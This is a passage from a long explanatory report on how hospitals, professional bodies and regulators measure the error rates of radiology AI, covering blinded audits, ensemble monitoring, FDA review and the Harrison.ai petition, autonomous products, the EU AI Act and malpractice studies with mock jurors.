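To correct this, hospitals can have radiologists read a random sample of scans without seeing the AI's results, and then compare the radiologists' reports with the AI's stored outputs. In the example, this would raise the number of recorded misses from 40 to 70. The audit would still leave out the 30 cancers that unaided radiologists miss, which could be found only with a better reference standard, such as follow-up.

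A blinded sample would also help the hospital measure how much its radiologists rely on the AI. If the sample is random, the AI should miss about as many cancers per thousand scans in the sample as in the rest. If radiologists report 70 of every hundred cancers the AI misses when they can't see its output, but only 40 when they can, then seeing the output must cause them to overlook 30 more in every hundred. The hospital can estimate this loss without knowing about every cancer.

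A hospital can create the sample by withholding the AI's results from the radiologist who reports the scan. This takes no extra reading time, but those patients lose any benefit of the AI. Alternatively, a second radiologist can read the scan later, which protects the patient but adds work. The hospital can't reduce that work by sampling only the scans that the AI cleared, because a radiologist who knew this would no longer be reading blind.

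The amount of work depends largely on how common the disease is. By the earlier calculation, measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 139 patients with the disease. Finding that many in breast screening takes about 23,000 examinations, or about 770 hours of radiologists' time if each blinded reading takes two minutes. Brain bleeds are much more common among patients who have a head CT. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, report that 16.7% of 8,935 head CT studies at Stanford in the second half of 2024 showed a bleed. At that rate, about 830 scans would be enough, and reading them would take roughly 70 hours at five minutes each.

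A large hospital could spare 70 hours if it thought the answer mattered, but few could spare 770. The result would describe only the period sampled, so the hospital would have to repeat the exercise to detect drift. Monitoring already competes with clinical work for radiologists' time. AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief* reports that AI is not reducing British radiologists' workloads overall, and that installing, monitoring and evaluating it takes time.

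### Ensemble monitoring

Ensemble monitoring checks a commercial AI product against several other models instead of a second radiologist. Fang and colleagues trained five neural networks to detect brain bleeds, using a public collection of 18,370 head CTs. Each network examines the same scan as the product and gives its own yes or no. The radiologist can be more confident in the product's result if all five networks agree with it, and should look more carefully if most disagree. The method doesn't require access to the product's code or the scan's true diagnosis.

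The team tested this on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. One of the products it monitored was a commercial model cleared by the FDA, which Fang and colleagues do not name. The results for that product were as follows:

| Product's result | Right, all five agree | Right, at least one disagrees | Wrong, at least one disagrees | Wrong, all five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 632 | 151 | 39 | 21 |
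| No bleed | 847 | 697 | 415 | 117 |

The product was right on 91% of the scans where all five networks agreed with it and on 65% of the others, so disagreement was a useful warning. But the product missed 532 bleeds, and in 117 of those cases (22%), all five networks missed the bleed too. Fang and colleagues put such joint failures, including false alarms, at about 4% of all scans, but the 22% is more relevant to a hospital worried about missed bleeds.

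The table is also an outside check of a product already on the market. The product found 783 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 60%, and correctly cleared 96% of the scans without one. The published counts add up to the right totals only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the product's results rather than the true diagnoses. This result doesn't establish the product's sensitivity in routine use, because the scans came from one institution and 45% of them showed a bleed. That is far more than in normal practice, so the sample may have contained an unusual mix of easy and difficult cases.

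The networks disagree with the product too often for a radiologist to re-examine every disputed scan. At least one network reported a bleed in 697 scans that the product had correctly called negative. The team therefore marked a negative result as doubtful only if all five networks reported a bleed. It then estimated the effect in groups of patients where 30%, 15% or 5% had a bleed, assuming that a radiologist who took a second look would always be right.

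Where 5% of patients had a bleed, checking the product's doubtful positive results improved the accuracy of its positive results by 38%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.14%. For negative results, the improvement was 0.41% and the false-alarm rate was 1.4%. About 2% of the product's negative results would be wrong in such a group, so the warning would have caught only around a fifth of the missed bleeds. The benefit for negative results clearly exceeded the false alarms only where 30% of patients had a bleed. In Stanford's emergency department, 6.5% of patients had a bleed, so the method would help least with missed bleeds in a setting where many patients arrive with new symptoms.

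An ensemble is most useful if its errors differ from those of the product. Here, the networks and the product tended to fail together on very small bleeds and on features that resemble a bleed, such as calcification. The product's developer hasn't disclosed its training data, so the product may have learned from the same public scans as the networks. Fang and colleagues warn that a unanimous wrong answer could give radiologists false confidence. This would be especially damaging if a hospital used the ensemble to justify reading some scans less carefully.

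Building an ensemble for each task also takes a large set of labelled scans, although the gains began to level off after about 10,000. A later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), reports that performance differed by gender, age and race. It suggests that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment. The team also proposes tracking the rate of agreement over time as a sign of drift, though it has not tested this. A fall in agreement could help a hospital decide when to carry out an audit, but it would not give the hospital an error rate.

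### Professional guidance and registries

The Royal College of Radiologists asks each British department to put a named person in charge of monitoring and keep an inventory of its AI products. Since October 2024, the law has required such an inventory for software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation, such as X-rays and CT scans. Departments should check how staff use the AI, whether it receives the right scans and returns results promptly, and whether its findings are accurate. The college prefers pathology results or the patient's final outcome as the reference standard, but accepts the radiologist's report or follow-up imaging. It leaves departments to decide sample sizes, how often to audit and what level of error should trigger action.

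Checking which scans the AI receives matters because a tool can cause harm without making a diagnostic error. In a hypothetical case from the guidance, a hospital uses AI to move urgent head CTs up the queue, but the tool isn't approved for children. A radiographer notices an abnormality on a child's scan and assumes the AI will flag it. The child has a bleed, but the scan isn't reported for several hours. An audit of the AI's accuracy would not include this case, because the tool was never meant to assess the scan.

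The college's main example of an audit concerns pneumothorax on chest X-rays. It is a suggested protocol rather than a study with results. The audit begins in "shadow mode", in which the AI analyses X-rays but clinicians cannot see its output, so the signed reports are free of its influence. When the AI and the report disagree, an expert reviews the X-ray. The department can then calculate an "enhanced detection rate":

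*enhanced detection rate = pneumothoraces the report missed but the AI found / all confirmed pneumothoraces*

If experts confirmed 200 cases, and the AI had found 6 that the reports missed, the AI would have caught an additional 3% of cases. The department can use this rate to estimate how many missed cases the AI might help catch, provided that clinicians act on correct flags. Once the AI is in use, the department repeats the audit and also checks whether emergency doctors recognise more cases before the radiologist's report arrives.

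Shadow mode avoids the contaminated reports of the earlier example, but only until the AI goes live. Even in shadow mode, the protocol counts a case as a true negative whenever the AI and the report agree that there is no pneumothorax, so a pneumothorax that both missed counts as a success for the AI. An expert who reviews only disagreements will never see it. If the expert also reviewed a random sample of the agreed negatives, that would address this, though it might take a large sample to find any misses.

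The guidance also includes a simpler audit of only the X-rays that the AI flagged. This measures the share of flags that are correct, but not how many cases the AI missed. For tracking drift, the college says that departments may not need experts to establish the correct diagnosis, as long as they use the same method each time. That holds only if radiologists' reliance on the AI also stays the same. The college suggests that a rise in disagreement between radiologists and the AI from 3% to 8% could prompt a review. A similar fall might also deserve one, since it could mean that radiologists have stopped questioning the AI.

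In the United States, the American College of Radiology (ACR, 2024) launched a registry called Assess-AI to monitor imaging AI in clinical use. Hospitals submit details of each imaging study, the AI's results, patient demographics and the text of the radiology report (ACR, *What Data is Used*). The ICE Community lists 12 supported uses, including detecting brain bleeds, pneumothorax and broken neck bones. Participating hospitals see how often the AI agrees with the radiology report, and how they compare with ACR benchmarks and similar facilities. The registry's reports to hospitals are specific to each algorithm and updated monthly (ACR, *Assess AI Report User Guide*).

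A registry pools data from many hospitals, so it includes many more patients with rare diseases than a single hospital could. A hospital might also discover a faulty installation if its agreement rate is far below that of others using the same product. But the registry measures agreement with signed reports, so pooling makes the figure more precise without removing its bias. If radiologists at most hospitals defer to the AI, the benchmark will be high, and a hospital whose radiologists read independently will appear to have a worse model.

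### How many hospitals evaluate their AI

The best recent figures come from an American hospital survey, but they aren't specific to imaging. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias. After installation, 79% monitored or evaluated models, though only 58% did so for all or most of them.

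These percentages probably overstate how much hospitals know about their models' errors. The survey included software for billing and scheduling as well as clinical predictions, and only 51% of hospitals responded. The respondent was typically the chief information officer, who might count any check as an evaluation. A further 18% didn't know whether their hospital monitored models after installation, and only about 3% said it did not. The survey did not cover whether hospitals had found out what happened to patients the model cleared.

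An earlier study using 2023 data gives lower figures. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, and Healthcare Dive adds that the hospitals used their own data for these tests. Chang and colleagues put the 2023 figure for accuracy at 80%, or 63% when counting only hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models. Much of the gap may therefore depend on whether hospitals that tested only a few models are counted. Hospitals that had more money or had built their own models were more likely to carry out evaluations. A small hospital that buys its software is less likely to check it, although it has the least reason to assume that the developer tested it on similar patients.

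There is less evidence on imaging, and it is less encouraging. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents were not comparing the AI's diagnostic accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Most of the projects their own interviewees described were not yet in full clinical use. The radiologists named a lack of resources as one of the biggest obstacles, along with uncertainty about how to monitor so many different products.

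A model can be in wide use without having been checked independently. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when researchers at the University of Michigan published a test covering about 38,000 hospital stays. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold they tested, the model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

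Sepsis is easier to audit than a missed cancer because it usually becomes apparent within days, while the patient is still in hospital. The Michigan team used ordinary hospital records, which many other hospitals using the model also had. The errors were measurable, but hospitals adopted the model before anyone outside the company had published a measurement on that scale.

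## How regulators treat errors that are hard to measure

Hospitals would need their own audits less if a regulator had already established how often a product is wrong. In the United States, the FDA reviews a company's evidence before a diagnostic AI goes on sale. Most of that evidence comes from archived images, and the agency has limited means of finding out how the product performs after sale. In October 2025, an AI company asked the FDA to move more of the checking to that later stage, and the agency had to decide how well anyone could detect errors then.

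### Review before sale

US law divides medical devices into three classes according to the controls they need. General controls, such as registration with the FDA, are enough for class I. Class II devices, which include most radiology AI, must also meet "special controls" that the FDA writes for each device type. Class III devices need full premarket approval, the most demanding route. As the FDA explained in a December 2025 notice, a company that wants to sell a class II device normally submits a premarket notification, known as a 510(k). The company cannot sell the device until the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate.

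The maker of a new kind of device that has no predicate can use the De Novo route, in which the FDA assesses the device on its own merits and writes special controls for the type. According to PolicyRisk's *FDA Gives Radiology Detection Software a Regulatory Middle Ground*, once the agency puts a device in class II this way, makers of similar products can use it as the predicate for the less burdensome 510(k).

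Substantial equivalence is a comparison, so clearance doesn't certify a particular error rate in use. Companies seeking clearance for detection or diagnosis tools have usually run a reader study, in which radiologists read a fixed set of cases with and without the AI. This tests the radiologist and the software together, but the diagnoses are already settled, and the share of cases with disease is usually far higher than in practice. The unnamed product that missed 40% of the brain bleeds in the Stanford test had FDA clearance, although that sample may have been unusually difficult.

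FDA review can be fairly quick. The agency received one 510(k) for triage software on 28 November 2025 and cleared it 95 days later, on 3 March 2026 (FDA, 2026). That doesn't include the time the company spent gathering its evidence.

The FDA has asked for more evidence for autonomous tools, because no clinician reads the image to catch the model's mistakes. The maker of IDx-DR, for example, had to run a prospective trial, which tests the tool on patients as they come into clinics instead of on stored images.

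### Updates approved in advance

An FDA clearance covers a particular version of the software, and a company that significantly changes the software normally has to submit another 510(k). This requirement protects patients from untested changes but also discourages updates that would correct errors. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) told the FDA that keeping a model "locked" may increase clinical risk as patients and imaging protocols change.

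The FDA's partial solution is the predetermined change control plan. In its original submission, a company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what result would justify releasing it. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, it might plan to retrain a lung nodule detector on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing the new version only if its sensitivity on a reserved test set is no lower than the current version's.

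These plans work for changes that the company can foresee and test on its own data. They are less effective against errors that arise at a single hospital, such as those that followed the mammography upgrade in British breast screening.

RSNA described the plans as voluntary and inconsistently implemented, and wanted the FDA to make them mandatory. It also asked for detailed version histories and long-term access to old versions, so that a hospital could run the old and new versions on the same scans when results changed unexpectedly. Without the old version, the hospital can't easily tell whether the change came from the software or from its own patients.

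### The Harrison.ai petition

In October 2025, Harrison.ai, an Australian developer whose products read chest X-rays and CT scans, asked the FDA to let companies sell some new products without a 510(k) if they already held a relevant clearance. The proposal covered software for detection, diagnosis, both together, and triage. Carey explained in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that a triage clearance would count only towards other triage products, while a clearance for any of the other three types would count towards all three.

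In exchange, companies would have to monitor their products after sale, make the AI's results exportable and supply only sites that trained their users. Users would have to be able to interpret the images without the AI. The FDA could still inspect the companies and manage recalls. In its announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*, the company estimated that the affected product codes accounted for about 15% of clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

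The main argument for the change was an "innovation gap" between the United States and other countries. Companies often seek US clearance for only a few of the findings that their software can report elsewhere. For example, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai's response to the decision, described the benefits of a system that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings, while the company's nine FDA clearances covered 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain CTs. The response also said that AI assisted with only around 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States. Harrison.ai has a stake in this figure, but it is compatible with surveys in which nearly half of radiologists use AI, since a radiologist may use it on very few scans.

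Regulation can also cause errors that nobody counts. If a radiologist overlooks an early lung cancer that an unavailable tool would have flagged, no database records the missing tool as the cause. Harrison.ai pointed out that the FDA tracks withdrawn applications and negative decisions, but doesn't systematically track when companies remove findings from a product in response to the agency's feedback. This makes it hard to estimate how much useful software the reviews keep out.

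However, a tool that checks for 100 findings is harder to audit than a tool that checks for one. If each finding had a specificity of 99% and errors were independent, about 63% of healthy patients would receive at least one false alarm. Estimating the sensitivity for each finding to within 5 percentage points could take 139 patients with that finding, by the earlier calculation, and some findings will be rare. A company could show that its software performs well overall while knowing little about how accurate it is on many findings.

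In January 2021, in the last days of the first Trump administration, the government had already proposed exempting a range of devices, including AI software, from these FDA reviews. The Biden administration withdrew the plan that April because it had been "published without adequate scientific support", according to AuntMinnie's *Biden administration nixes FDA plan to lift reviews of AI software*. Harrison.ai's proposal was narrower and added duties that apply after a device is sold.

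### Conditions and objections

Radiologists' organisations disagreed about whether monitoring could make the exemption acceptable. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) neither endorsed nor outright opposed the petition, but set out ten recommendations in case the FDA granted it. Several of these would have made errors easier for outsiders to measure.

In the most demanding of these, the college wanted companies to make their products compatible with an independent national registry and to sell exempted products only to sites contracted to take part. The registry would compare results across hospitals and break them down by type of patient and equipment. The college offered its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example, so it stood to benefit from the rule. Assess-AI measures only agreement with signed reports.

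The college also worried about losing public information. When the FDA clears a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence, which is the main public source on how most of these products perform. Exempted products would have no such summary, so the college asked for a public "model card" for each product, along with summaries of the company's monitoring plan and its results. Hospitals could read the plan before signing a contract.

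Other recommendations would have narrowed eligibility. The college feared that a company might get a simple product cleared just so that it could exempt a more difficult one from review. It suggested that clearance for chest X-ray software should not let a company skip review for chest CT software, because the images differ too much, but that experience with chest CT might be enough for abdominal CT. It also suggested that clearance for a narrow model should not normally exempt one built on a foundation model, a large model that can perform many tasks.

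The college also explained that the FDA's existing database of device problems, MAUDE, is a poor source of data on AI errors because it depends on complaints. Radiologists who disagree with the AI rarely think it worth interrupting their work to file one, and simply record their diagnosis in the patient's report. Errors that radiologists don't notice are even less likely to reach the database. The college wanted a separate channel for hospitals and registries to report performance problems to the FDA, as well as random and targeted audits of companies' monitoring.

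RSNA opposed the exemption. It argued that failures in radiology AI may go unnoticed because a missed finding looks like a normal result. It considered surveillance after sale too underdeveloped to replace a review, and noted that an exemption would cover new products as well as updates. It added that a company's success with mammograms is poor evidence that its software will find lung nodules.

Some of the college's members were also concerned about who would validate and monitor the AI. Hospitals receive no dedicated payment for this work, so large institutions might manage it while small practices relied on the manufacturer's assurances. An exemption could therefore have left the hospitals least able to check for errors with the poorest measurements of them.

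### The FDA's refusal

If the FDA had not responded within 180 days, the law would have treated the petition as granted. The agency refused it in a 16-page letter dated 1 April 2026, after receiving more than 45 comments, most of them opposed. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency argued that the exemption would not be in the public interest and that the agency could not legally allow it.

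Part of the letter concerned whether an earlier clearance shows that a company can be trusted with later products. "Holding a 510(k) clearance may not reflect that a manufacturer is proficient," the FDA wrote, as quoted in Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The agency had put every submission over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold. It did so in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results, even though many of the companies already had a clearance for similar software.

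Harrison.ai saw the same statistic as a sign that the FDA's expectations might be at fault. The holds could mean that experienced companies still submit weak evidence, or that the agency asks for evidence that makes little difference to patients. A hold only pauses the review while the company answers questions, so it doesn't show that a product was unsafe. Knowing how often those questions led a company to correct a serious fault would be more informative.

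The agency also objected that companies would assess their own products' risks and decide what monitoring was proportionate. The petition included no way for the FDA to evaluate those plans.

The FDA generally considers four factors before exempting a class II device. Three are the device type's history of risks or misleading claims, how well its necessary characteristics are understood, and whether changes could move it into another class. The fourth, the part of the letter most relevant to auditability, is whether users could readily detect harmful changes, by visual examination or routine testing, "before causing harm". A device can also satisfy this factor if changes would not materially increase the risk of injury, incorrect diagnosis or ineffective treatment.

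Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists would readily detect such changes because they see the images alongside the AI's output. The FDA disagreed, Carey reports, replying that nobody may know whether the radiologist's reading and the AI's output match the patient's true condition until that output has led to a misdiagnosis. In screening mammography, for instance, a doctor often cannot tell a correct flag from a false one without a biopsy.

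The FDA kept requiring a review before sale partly because it didn't believe that users could find errors in time. This is direct evidence that hard-to-detect errors affect regulation. But companies regularly pass the review, and the agency cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through the 510(k) route in 2025 alone. The FDA's refusal to drop the requirement is therefore much better evidence that regulation delays products, raises costs and limits the range of findings they cover than that it prevents hospitals from deploying AI.

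Better auditing might not have changed the decision either. If a hospital could calculate its AI's error rate precisely at the end of each year, the model would be auditable, but some patients would already have been harmed. The FDA's factor is whether errors can be detected before they harm patients. The agency would presumably also have kept its legal objection and its doubts about companies judging their own plans.

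The letter's reasoning about assistive tools implies that human review is a weaker safeguard than the term "assistive" suggests, if radiologists who read every image cannot be relied on to notice that the AI has become less accurate. They may still correct many individual errors without recognising a pattern.

After the refusal, Harrison.ai endorsed a proposal to replace reader studies with tests of the software alone as the primary evidence for clearance. It argued that reader studies are expensive and often unlike real practice, and that clinicians routinely verify the AI's recommendations. The American College of Radiology had suggested something similar for exempted devices, if the users were qualified to read the images themselves. But testing the software alone cannot show whether doctors trust it too much, or whether it leads to extra biopsies, as the mammography software of the late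 1990s did.

### Monitoring in exchange for uncertainty

In September 2025, shortly before the petition, the FDA requested comment on monitoring in *Measuring and Evaluating Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Device Performance in the Real-World*. It asked which measures of performance people used after deployment, where their data came from, what should trigger a response, and how clinicians' use of a device affects its performance. The request set no new requirements. It suggests that the agency did not yet have a settled method for measuring errors in use, which fits its reluctance six months later to rely on monitoring.

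In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative devices, which produce text or other content instead of a score. The paper raises the idea of accepting more uncertainty about a device before it is sold in return for monitoring it afterwards. Harrison.ai had made a related proposal, but it would have removed FDA review for eligible products.

Whether this trade-off is reasonable depends on how quickly monitoring finds a fault. Suppose that 20 clinics each screen 10,000 people a year for a cancer that affects 6 in every 1,000. Together they would examine 139 people with cancer in about six weeks, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points. But if the clinics can discover missed cancers only by waiting for symptoms, the estimate might take a year or more. In that year, an AI with a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90% would miss an extra 120 cancers,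 although radiologists would catch some of them. Pooling data provides enough patients but doesn't reveal the missed cancers any sooner. The trade-off looks much more reasonable for a brain bleed, which a second reading or another scan can often confirm within days.

With generative devices, it is also hard to decide what counts as an error. A drafted report can omit a finding, place it in the wrong lung or exaggerate its severity, and two correct reports may use different words. An auditor has to turn the text into a list of findings and weigh their importance before calculating a measure such as sensitivity. Radiologists' edits to the drafts are a convenient source of data, but they leave out any errors the radiologists missed.

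In 2026, two companies announced that the FDA had granted Breakthrough Device Designation to their software for drafting radiology reports. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026) covers Aidoc's First Read, which analyses chest X-rays and generates preliminary report text. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation for Foundation Model Based Draft Radiology* (2026) covers Harrison.ai's software.

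A breakthrough designation gives a company earlier and more frequent contact with the FDA, and priority when the agency reviews its submission, but the company must still obtain authorisation before selling the product in the United States. The FDA grants designations to devices that could diagnose or treat serious conditions more effectively, and it does so before it has reviewed the full evidence. Designations for report-drafting tools therefore show that the FDA is interested in them, but provide very little information about how often the tools are wrong.

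### Two autonomous exceptions

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, reached the US market in 2018 through the De Novo route. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes its trial. Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes the system. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no previous experience of retinal imaging took the photographs. The system had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91% for more-than-mild disease, above the preset goals of 85% and 82.5%. It gave a result for 96% of the participants whose eyes the experts could assess.

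These errors were measurable partly because participants had more detailed photographs and scans taken for the trial, which an independent centre graded without seeing the AI's results. The team therefore knew which patients had the disease, including among those the AI had cleared, and this avoided verification bias. The disease was also common, affecting nearly a quarter of the participants who could be analysed, and fewer than 200 diseased patients were enough to estimate sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points.

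The limits on image quality excluded some of the cases the system was most likely to get wrong, but they also shifted work to eye specialists. To repeat the measurement today, a clinic would still have to arrange better examinations for some of the people the system cleared. Regular rescreening helps catch missed cases because diabetic eye disease usually develops slowly, but the same system might miss the same patient twice.

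ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has had European certification since 2022. It issues a report by itself only when it classifies a chest X-ray as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists provided the reference standard.

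| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would report alone | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| AI leaves to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

The AI's sensitivity for abnormal X-rays was 99.1%, compared with about 72% for the original radiology reports, although the reporting radiologists may have deliberately left out minor findings. The AI's sensitivity was high partly because it would have cleared only about 8.5% of the X-rays as normal without a radiologist. Of those 130 X-rays, 10 were abnormal, a false omission rate of 7.7%. Only one of the ten had a finding that the study classed as critical, but with so few X-rays, the true rate of critical misses could be as high as about 4%.

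A hospital could check this kind of product after installation because the X-rays that the AI reports alone are a small, identifiable group. If radiologists reread 500 of them, they would expect to find about 38 abnormal ones at the Danish rate. At two minutes each, this would take about 17 hours. In the cancer screening example, a similar sample of cleared examinations would probably contain no missed cancers. The check would still miss abnormalities that radiologists can't see on an X-ray, and it would estimate the rate of dangerous errors much less precisely than the rate of minor ones.

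Both products fit the idea that autonomous use comes first where errors can be measured. But each also either performs a task with limited consequences or uses a cautious threshold, so the two cases can't show that measurability was the deciding factor.

### The EU AI Act

European medical-device law requires manufacturers to monitor products after sale. The EU AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI medical devices that need assessment by an independent certification body, as most diagnostic imaging AI does.

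The Act requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop using it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. A hospital could plausibly meet this duty for a product such as ChestLink without having a doctor read every image, by reviewing samples and switching the product off if errors increased, though regulators may interpret the duty more strictly.

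Developers must also build in automatic logging and run a monitoring system that collects performance data throughout the product's life. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with suitable training, monitor the system according to its instructions and report serious problems. These duties give an auditor a record of what the AI did, but the Act doesn't set a sample size or require hospitals to establish the true diagnosis of every patient the AI cleared.

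The duties for AI in medical devices were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. Hospitals will then have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require longer. An interval cancer may appear a year or two after screening, so a hospital that keeps logs for only six months could lose the AI's record before anyone discovers the error.

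## Liability, payment and the scope of the job

Even if regulators let AI issue reports on its own, hospitals might want a doctor to sign them. Courts and malpractice insurers are used to holding a doctor responsible, and American payers are used to paying for a doctor's interpretation. Most AI products also look for one disease on a scan that could show dozens. If these are the real obstacles, measuring a model's error rate more accurately would do little to remove them.

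### Malpractice exposure

Diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of American malpractice payouts, according to Works in Progress, and radiologists are frequent defendants. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. Images add to the risk of a lawsuit because anyone can look at them again after a patient is harmed. Leonard Berlin, who studied radiology lawsuits in Illinois, wrote that once somebody points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and struggle to excuse the radiologist who missed it, according to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. An AI flag points out the abnormality before the harm occurs, and some hospitals store the AI's findings permanently with the images.

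If liability limits deployment, the use of AI should depend on who pays for its mistakes. Two hospitals with equally good audits would use AI differently if only one had a vendor's promise to cover damages. Radiologists would also order extra scans after flags they believed to be false, even if they knew exactly how often the AI was wrong. The auditability explanation doesn't predict either behavior.

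Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that there are few established precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Researchers have studied the question with mock jurors instead of court cases.

### Experiments with mock jurors

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues. They asked 652 participants to judge a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Another 682 judged a radiologist who missed a lung cancer, and that patient died.

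Each case had five versions. In one, the radiologist used no AI. In two, the AI also found nothing, and participants in one of these learned its false omission rate, the share of cleared cases that have the disease. In the other two, the AI correctly flagged the abnormality but the radiologist disagreed, and participants in one of these learned its false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong.

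When the AI had flagged the abnormality and participants did not know its error rate, 72.9% sided with the patient in the bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case. If the team divided participants evenly, each percentage has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. Participants were less likely to side with the patient when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, even though the radiologist's mistake and the patient's harm were the same. Bernstein said that missing something the AI correctly finds could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

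Fewer participants ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate. Bettelheim describes a common assumption that AI in medicine is never wrong, and a juror who believes this will see no good reason to dismiss a flag. In the earlier example of 10,000 screening examinations, 994 of the AI's 1,048 flags were false. A juror who knew that would understand that a careful radiologist has to dismiss most flags and will occasionally dismiss a correct one. The false omission rate, the share of all-clears that are wrong, can help a radiologist who agreed with the AI. In the same example it was only about 1 in 1,500, so the radiologist could reasonably find an all-clear reassuring.

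A published error rate could also mislead a jury. The false discovery rate falls as the disease becomes more common, and a patient with sudden neurological symptoms is much more likely to have a bleed than the typical head CT patient. A hospital-wide rate would therefore make dismissing that patient's flag look more reasonable than it was. The patient's lawyer could ask for the rate among similar patients, but few hospitals will have measured it.

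Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the order of reading matters, in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the preprint of a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026. All 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist saw no bleed, and the patient received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, both before and after seeing it.

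| Radiologist's reading | Participants | Found a breach of duty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, after seeing the AI's result | 142 | 106 | 74.7% |
| Before and after seeing the AI's result | 140 | 74 | 52.9% |

The difference is about 22 percentage points, and allowing for chance it could be anywhere from 11 to 33. The first row closely matches the 72.9% from the earlier experiment, which used the same hypothetical case. According to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, jurors may regard a single reading as passive deference to the machine. That explanation fits poorly for a radiologist who overruled the machine. Perhaps participants gave credit for extra effort, in which case two readings without AI might have helped just as much.

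According to AJMC (2026), the study can't predict what happens in real cases, and nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI also misses the abnormality. Participants in such studies read a short description, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also end without a jury verdict. The experiments are better evidence that disagreement with AI and knowledge of its error rate affect blame than they are of how often radiologists would lose in court.

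Experiments on treatment advice have had more mixed results. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested 2,000 American adults, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test and extended it to Germany. In the scenario, an AI recommends either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, the doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7.

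American participants rated doctors 5.45 on average for accepting standard advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. For non-standard advice, the ratings were 5.16 and 5.03, which the team treated as equivalent. German doctors, whose profession supplies the court-appointed experts in such cases, also rated accepting standard advice higher than rejecting it (6.03 against 5.31). Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law is not necessarily a barrier to the use of AI. They excluded over 40% of participants from the analysis, mostly under preset rules on attention and completion, and the responses date from 2023 and 2024.

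In these experiments, liability gives doctors a reason to follow AI once a hospital has installed it. Liability could still deter radiologists from using AI at all, since a flag they dismiss can become evidence in court. No scenario had jurors judge a hospital that let AI report a scan without a doctor, so the experiments provide little evidence on autonomous use.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association adopted a policy of seeking laws that would protect doctors who decline an AI's recommendation and make vendors liable for defective products, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. If some states pass such laws and others don't, researchers could compare how hospitals in the two groups of states use the same products. Other laws may keep doctors involved regardless of error rates. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in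 Health Care* reports that a California law enacted in 2026 will, from January 2027, require health facilities to ensure that clinicians using AI retain independent judgment.

### Insurance exclusions and vendor indemnity

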